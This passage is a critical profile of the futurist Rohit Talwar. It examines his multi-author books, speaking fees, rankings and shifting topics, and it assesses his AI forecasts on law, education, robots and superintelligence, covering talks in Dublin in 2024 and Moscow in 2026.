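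The drawback is that contributors get little space. Chapters in *The Future of Business* average fewer than ten pages. Fast Future's 2018 *Call for chapter proposals* for *The Next Five Years* set a limit of 2,000 words, and the firm said it would prefer a good 500-word piece to a longer one with less substance. Keeping chapters short is a sensible way to hold readers' attention, but 500 words is only enough to propose an idea such as a twice-yearly quarantine month, and far too few to work out what it would cost, who would enforce it and whether it would save lives.

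Outside opinion is of limited help in judging the multi-contributor format. IAPP's *Book review*, from the privacy specialists' professional association, was enthusiastic about *Technology vs. Humanity*, though the reviewer noted that Leonhard asks many more questions than he answers. Leonhard was about to speak at the association's congress, and his is the only book that does not use that format. The futurist Frank Diana recommended several of Fast Future's books on his blog in *Fast Future Research* and called *The Future of Business* a "must read", but did not assess its arguments in any detail. On Goodreads, the paperback of *The Future of Business* averages 3.83 out of 5 from only 12 ratings.

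Talwar's agency, Speakers Associates, tells clients in its 2026 biography of him that his multi-author books base his talks on current collective intelligence, rather than on one person's view frozen at a particular time. However, putting many essays in one book does not combine them into a shared judgement, which is what a Delphi survey of experts tries to produce. The books are also not very current, since the newest in the biography are the two pandemic volumes from 2020 and 2021.

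## What does Talwar tell audiences, and how did AI become his main subject?

Talwar tells audiences that technology, and AI above all, could change most industries within a decade or two, and that they should start experimenting now and make sure people benefit. In the 2000s he spoke mostly about travel, China and other emerging economies. AI became prominent in his publicity around 2015, shared space with the pandemic and cryptocurrency in the early 2020s, and was the main topic again by 2024.

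### The speaking business

Companies, trade associations, governments and conference organisers hire Talwar, often through agencies. The London Speaker Bureau lists Mastercard, Microsoft, Heathrow Airport and the European Commission among his recent clients. It puts his fee at €10,001 to €20,000, while Speakers Associates gives a range of €12,000 to €40,000. The London Speaker Bureau's page describes his 2017 books as recent, so his fee may have risen since it was written, or the agencies may use different bands. The fees clients actually pay are unknown, and the Speakers Associates range seems to be a rough guide, since it is the same for every region and for virtual talks.

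Speakers Associates also credits him with more than 1,500 keynotes and workshops in over 70 countries. Counting from the founding of Fast Future in 1999, that is about 55 a year, a heavy but possible schedule for a professional speaker. SpeakInc's *Rohit Talwar Profile*, which dates from late 2021 or after, gives the total as more than 2,000. At least one of these figures must be out of date or a loose estimate, and neither agency lists the talks.

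The number of countries has also grown unevenly. It was 35 in London Speaker Bureau Asia's older biography, 40 in Saxton's and 70 by the 2016 World Government Summit in Dubai, but it has barely changed in the ten years since. Talwar may mostly have returned to countries he already knew, or the agencies may have kept copying the same number.

### How much the rankings mean

Many of Talwar's biographies mention that *The Independent* once put him among the world's top ten futurists. Speak Out UK, another agency, dates this to 2006, and the Lifeboat Foundation dates it to January of that year. But the biographies do not give the article's title or explain how the newspaper chose the ten. Some describe the paper as "profiling" him, others as "nominating" him. The listing is probably real, given the specific date, but it is now 20 years old and predates all of Fast Future's own books.

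More recently, Global Gurus, which publishes lists of 30 leading names in fields such as sales, leadership and futurism, ranked Talwar third in its *World's Top 30 Futurist Professionals for 2025* and second in its 2026 list. Global Gurus says in *Best Futurist Speakers and Thought Leaders 2026* that it ranks people on "research, results and public votes", and visitors to its website can nominate candidates and vote. Public votes favour speakers who have a large following or ask their followers to take part. The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence that Talwar is well known among people who follow professional speakers, but poor evidence that his forecasts are good. Speakers Associates goes too far in calling him "verifiably credentialled" because of it.

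### From China and travel to AI

Many of Talwar's speaker biographies are undated, but they show what he and his agencies expected clients to buy, so they help trace how his subjects changed.

Much of Speak Out UK's profile of Talwar seems to date from the mid-2000s. It describes him as an adviser on the rise of Asia who was writing a book about China's effect on global business, though his later lists of publications do not include the book. He also offered talks on the enlargement of the European Union, and had run the consultation for a Ministry of Defence study of strategic trends to 2030. London Speaker Bureau Asia's biography, probably from a few years later, focuses on China, India, travel and business events. Neither mentions AI, although Talwar had worked on it at British Telecom. By about 2010, soon after the financial crisis, Saxton was offering him as a speaker on "winning in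 a downturn".

AI had become a selling point for Talwar by the 2016 World Government Summit. According to his summit biography, he had received worldwide coverage for his "controversial views" on the dramatic effects of AI and on the possibility that today's children will live to 120 or more and work until they are 100. The biography also gives spring 2016 as the planned publication date for *A Very Human Future*, which came out about two years later.

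In *How to play the change game*, a London Business School article Talwar wrote at around the same time, AI was still only one technology among many, mentioned once in a list that includes 3D printing, drones and synthetic biology. The article's main idea is "exponential" thinking. Computing power gets cheaper at a compounding rate, and Talwar urged companies to look for improvements of 10, 20 or 100 times in the rest of their business instead of a few per cent a year.

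His examples look weaker now. He pointed out that Airbnb had 90 times more bedrooms per employee than the average hotel group, but Airbnb's hosts, who are not employees, do much of the work that hotel staff would do. His best example was Local Motors, an American company that closed in 2022. Its 3D-printed car had about 50 components, compared with roughly 5,000 in a typical Ford. Talwar also thought Facebook could outdo the banks by renting out users' spare rooms and auctioning their travel plans. Facebook later tried to launch a digital currency but gave up after regulators resisted.

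AI became prominent in Talwar's work in 2017 with *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*. That October Talwar, Wells and Whittington wrote about disruptive technology for the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales. But a conference biography from 2017 or 2018 describes his specialism more broadly as the future of business and the effects of "exponential technologies".

Then the pandemic "wiped out our entire in-person speaking business", Talwar told TechRound. The firm had to learn to hold the attention of an online audience that the speaker could not see. It gave talks on how the pandemic might develop, started a webinar series and did quick studies of aviation, one of the industries hit hardest. By late 2021 it was planning webinars and training courses on the crypto economy. In SpeakInc's profile, from about this period or a little later, AI comes last in the list of topics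 Talwar helps clients with, after sustainability, crypto, blockchains and metaverses (shared virtual worlds).

AI was prominent again when he spoke in Dublin in September 2024, and it is the first topic in Speakers Associates' 2026 profile of him. But none of the five standard talks in that profile is only about AI, and another agency bills him as an "Economic Futurist". AI is his main subject in the sense that he brings it into most of what he says.

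So AI's rise among Talwar's subjects was uneven. He has tended to speak about what clients were already thinking about, such as China during its boom, the downturn after the crash, and crypto when prices were near a peak. This is a sensible way to sell talks, but it is less impressive from someone who also sells early warning. AI is a partial exception because he had a book on it in 2017, though it was already a popular business topic by then. He then seems to have given crypto and metaverses at least as much prominence as AI shortly before ChatGPT made AI the subject audiences most wanted to hear about.

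### The argument of *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*

The "stupidity" in the book's title refers to narrow, short-term and alarmist human thinking about AI. The book's alternative is to take a long view and plan deliberately for AI that serves people.

In the introduction, available on Perlego, Talwar and Romero write that some people consider AI another over-hyped technology, while others believe it could remake the world, either by releasing human potential or by leading to "the effective end of life on the planet". Talwar and Romero lean towards the second view of AI's importance and call AI unlike any earlier technology, but they think it is too early to know how far or how fast it will spread.

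Their practical advice is to try out several responses before they are needed, which makes sense if nobody knows how many jobs AI will remove. The book's proposals include changes to education, retraining, guaranteed basic incomes, taxes on robots, support for new businesses, research that could create new industries, and help with the effects on mental health. The proposals work reasonably well together. Retraining is useful only if there are new jobs to train for, and new businesses and research could create them. A basic income would protect people if there were still too few jobs, and a robot tax might help to pay for it.

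The last two are the most contentious. A robot tax charges companies for replacing workers with machines. It is hard to define what counts as a robot (a spreadsheet might, for example), and the tax could discourage the productivity gains that would make a basic income affordable. One chapter on the idea has "Far Sighted or Fanciful?" in its title, so the book at least treats the doubts seriously. Finland tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018 by giving 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. They reported better wellbeing than a comparison group and worked slightly more. These results are encouraging, but the payment was small and went to people who were already out of work, so the trial is weak evidence of what would happen if AI removed a large share of all jobs.

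The book is also less clear about who should act. Talwar and Romero write mainly for business leaders, who can retrain their staff and invest in new ventures. But only governments can introduce a robot tax or a national basic income, and a company that keeps its workers while its competitors automate may lose business.

Talwar was more direct about this in Dublin, where he spoke at a summit on disruptive technology run by Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that supports Irish companies. Silicon Republic's *How do we ensure disruptive tech is in the right hands?* (2024) reports that he called for regulation and guardrails, especially for the larger technology companies, and that he also expected competition to weaken them. He compared the 230 million users of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, with Google's 5 billion, and recalled that General Electric had once seemed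 unbeatable too. Dominant companies can fall, as he says, but regulation is the stronger part of his answer, because General Electric's decline took many years and DuckDuckGo still has only about 1% of the search market.

### The law firms of 2020 and 2025

Two of the book's chapters on the law have dates in their titles. One describes a legal project manager's day on 1 June 2020, and the other concerns the "Most Exponential Law Firms" of 2025. They are scenarios, so it would be unfair to judge them as predictions, but the dates imply that large changes could come within three to eight years.

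On the first date, 1 June 2020, most office lawyers in Britain and the United States were actually working from home because of the pandemic, which had changed their working day more than AI had.

The book was right that AI would move into legal work, but much too optimistic about how quickly. Allen & Overy, one of the clients the London Speaker Bureau names, announced in February 2023 that its lawyers would use an AI assistant called Harvey. In May 2025 the regulator for solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help recover small unpaid debts. Garfield is probably the closest thing to an exponential law firm, because software does most of the work a solicitor would normally charge for, but it handles only one simple kind of case. By 2025 most large firms still employed thousands of lawyers and charged by the hour, and none had become 10 times more productive,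 the lowest figure in Talwar's London Business School article.

### What makes a future "very human"

Talwar uses the phrase "very human future" to mean one in which technology is adopted for the benefit of people. *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* is about how society might cope with AI. *A Very Human Future*, at least in the version he now offers as a talk, focuses on organisations. According to Speakers Associates, he thinks they spend too much time on whether to adopt AI and too little on what kind of organisation they want to be afterwards. The talk gives leaders a checklist for judging whether an investment in technology serves the values they claim to hold.

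This is a useful question, because a company can easily buy an AI system to cut costs and notice only later that it has lost the staff who understood its customers. But the principle does not settle cases in which some people gain and others lose. For example, a bank that replaces its call centre with AI may give customers faster answers at any hour but put hundreds of people out of work.

Talwar opened the Dublin talk with a scenario in which someone watching a film about Japan is immediately offered a trip there. Clothes are waiting at the destination, along with a 3D printer to make more. An AI companion translates, drones film the trip, and strangers make tiny payments to watch. Talwar knew that some listeners would find this exciting and others terrifying. His talks have long had this effect, judging by a testimonial on Speak Out UK's page: "Interesting. Mind-bending. Scary I loved it!"

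He also suggested that an AI companion could coach people through online dating, for example by telling them they were talking about themselves too much. The idea was a variation on the AI matchmaking he had described on The Futurists two years earlier. Jenny Darmody, Silicon Republic's editor, wondered whether users would end up in a relationship with the person or the bot. Talwar agreed that there could be some manipulation, but said the prompts would help people who have something to say but don't know how to say it. Both points are fair, since a hint to ask more questions is much like advice from a friend, while a bot that writes every message is closer to impersonation. Talwar's principle would be more useful if he specified how much help is too much.

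### Moscow, September 2026

Talwar's most recent well-documented talk was at the second Moscow Startup Summit on 29 September 2026, in a session on five technology sectors in 2035. The Moscow city government and Sber, Russia's largest bank, organised the summit, and more than 4,500 people took part (ITWeb, *More than 4 500 people took part in second Moscow Startup Summit*, 2026).

The fullest account is *Футуролог рассказал, как ИИ изменит бизнес, роботов, медицину, образование и космос*, published by the regional Russian news site Псковская Лента Новостей, which credits Sber for the information. *Futurist outlines an AI vision* (Gibson, 2026) matches it almost sentence for sentence in English. Both therefore probably come from one press release, and the quotations may have been translated into Russian and back into English.

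Talwar expected individuals to keep getting faster at their own work with AI. He thought small companies and creative businesses would change especially quickly, and large corporations more slowly. Corporate leaders are happy for staff to use AI to write reports and analyse data, he said, but become nervous when AI agents make decisions or run a whole process. They worry about "who is responsible if something goes wrong" and why anyone would still need them. This is the most convincing part of the talk, because large corporations have been his main clients for decades, so he has seen how they resist change, and because he acknowledged that some of the resistance is about status.

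In education, he expected every student to have a personal AI teacher within three to eight years. A teacher with 30 pupils can give each of them at most two minutes of individual attention in an hour, while an AI can work with one student the whole time and explain a differential equation fifty times if needed. But attention is only part of teaching. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Talwar's forecast could well come true, but whether students benefit depends on how the AI teacher is designed.

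He also proposed that people study for free and then pay a percentage of their income for life. If one person in a class became a millionaire, their payments would fund much of the next generation's education. Yale University tried something similar in the 1970s, with each class repaying its tuition loans as a group. Many low earners did not pay and high earners could buy their way out, so the rest faced years of extra payments until Yale cancelled the debts. A national scheme could avoid some of these problems by collecting payments through the tax system, but it would then be very close to an ordinary graduate tax.

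Talwar's boldest claim about robots was that China would be able to sell humanoids for $1,000 or less. This is plausible for the simplest machines. In October 2025 the Beijing company Noetix announced a small humanoid called Bumi for just under 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. But Bumi is the height of a young child and meant for education and entertainment. Talwar said the real shift would come from robots that do real work, and humanoids built for factories cost many times more. The Russian account also gives a price of about 100,000 roubles, little more than $1,000, for three-bedroom houses that China is supposedly already printing. That price is harder to believe and looks like a translation error. It does not appear in Gibson's version.

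Talwar ended by describing three stages of AI. Today's AI writes well and creates images but cannot drive a car. The next kind will do every human task in parallel and improve continuously, which goes somewhat further than the usual definition of artificial general intelligence. The last is superintelligence, which will be smarter than people. The press release gives no dates for the later stages.

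His description of the first stage was out of date, because Waymo was already running driverless taxis. He may have meant that a chatbot can't drive, which is fairer, since Waymo's cars use a system built for driving. But by 2026 general-purpose AI systems were also writing software and completing long tasks with little supervision, so text and images were a small part of what they could do.

He was hopeful about superintelligence. He said it could create new areas of the economy and perhaps solve some of the world's biggest problems. He mentioned that half the world earns less than $7 a day, which is close to World Bank estimates, and that about half of all food goes to waste, though United Nations figures suggest about a third. The account doesn't cover how people would keep control of such a system. Sber's press office may have cut that part, but the omission is striking because the 2017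 book has a chapter on superintelligent machines called "Living with the Enemy".
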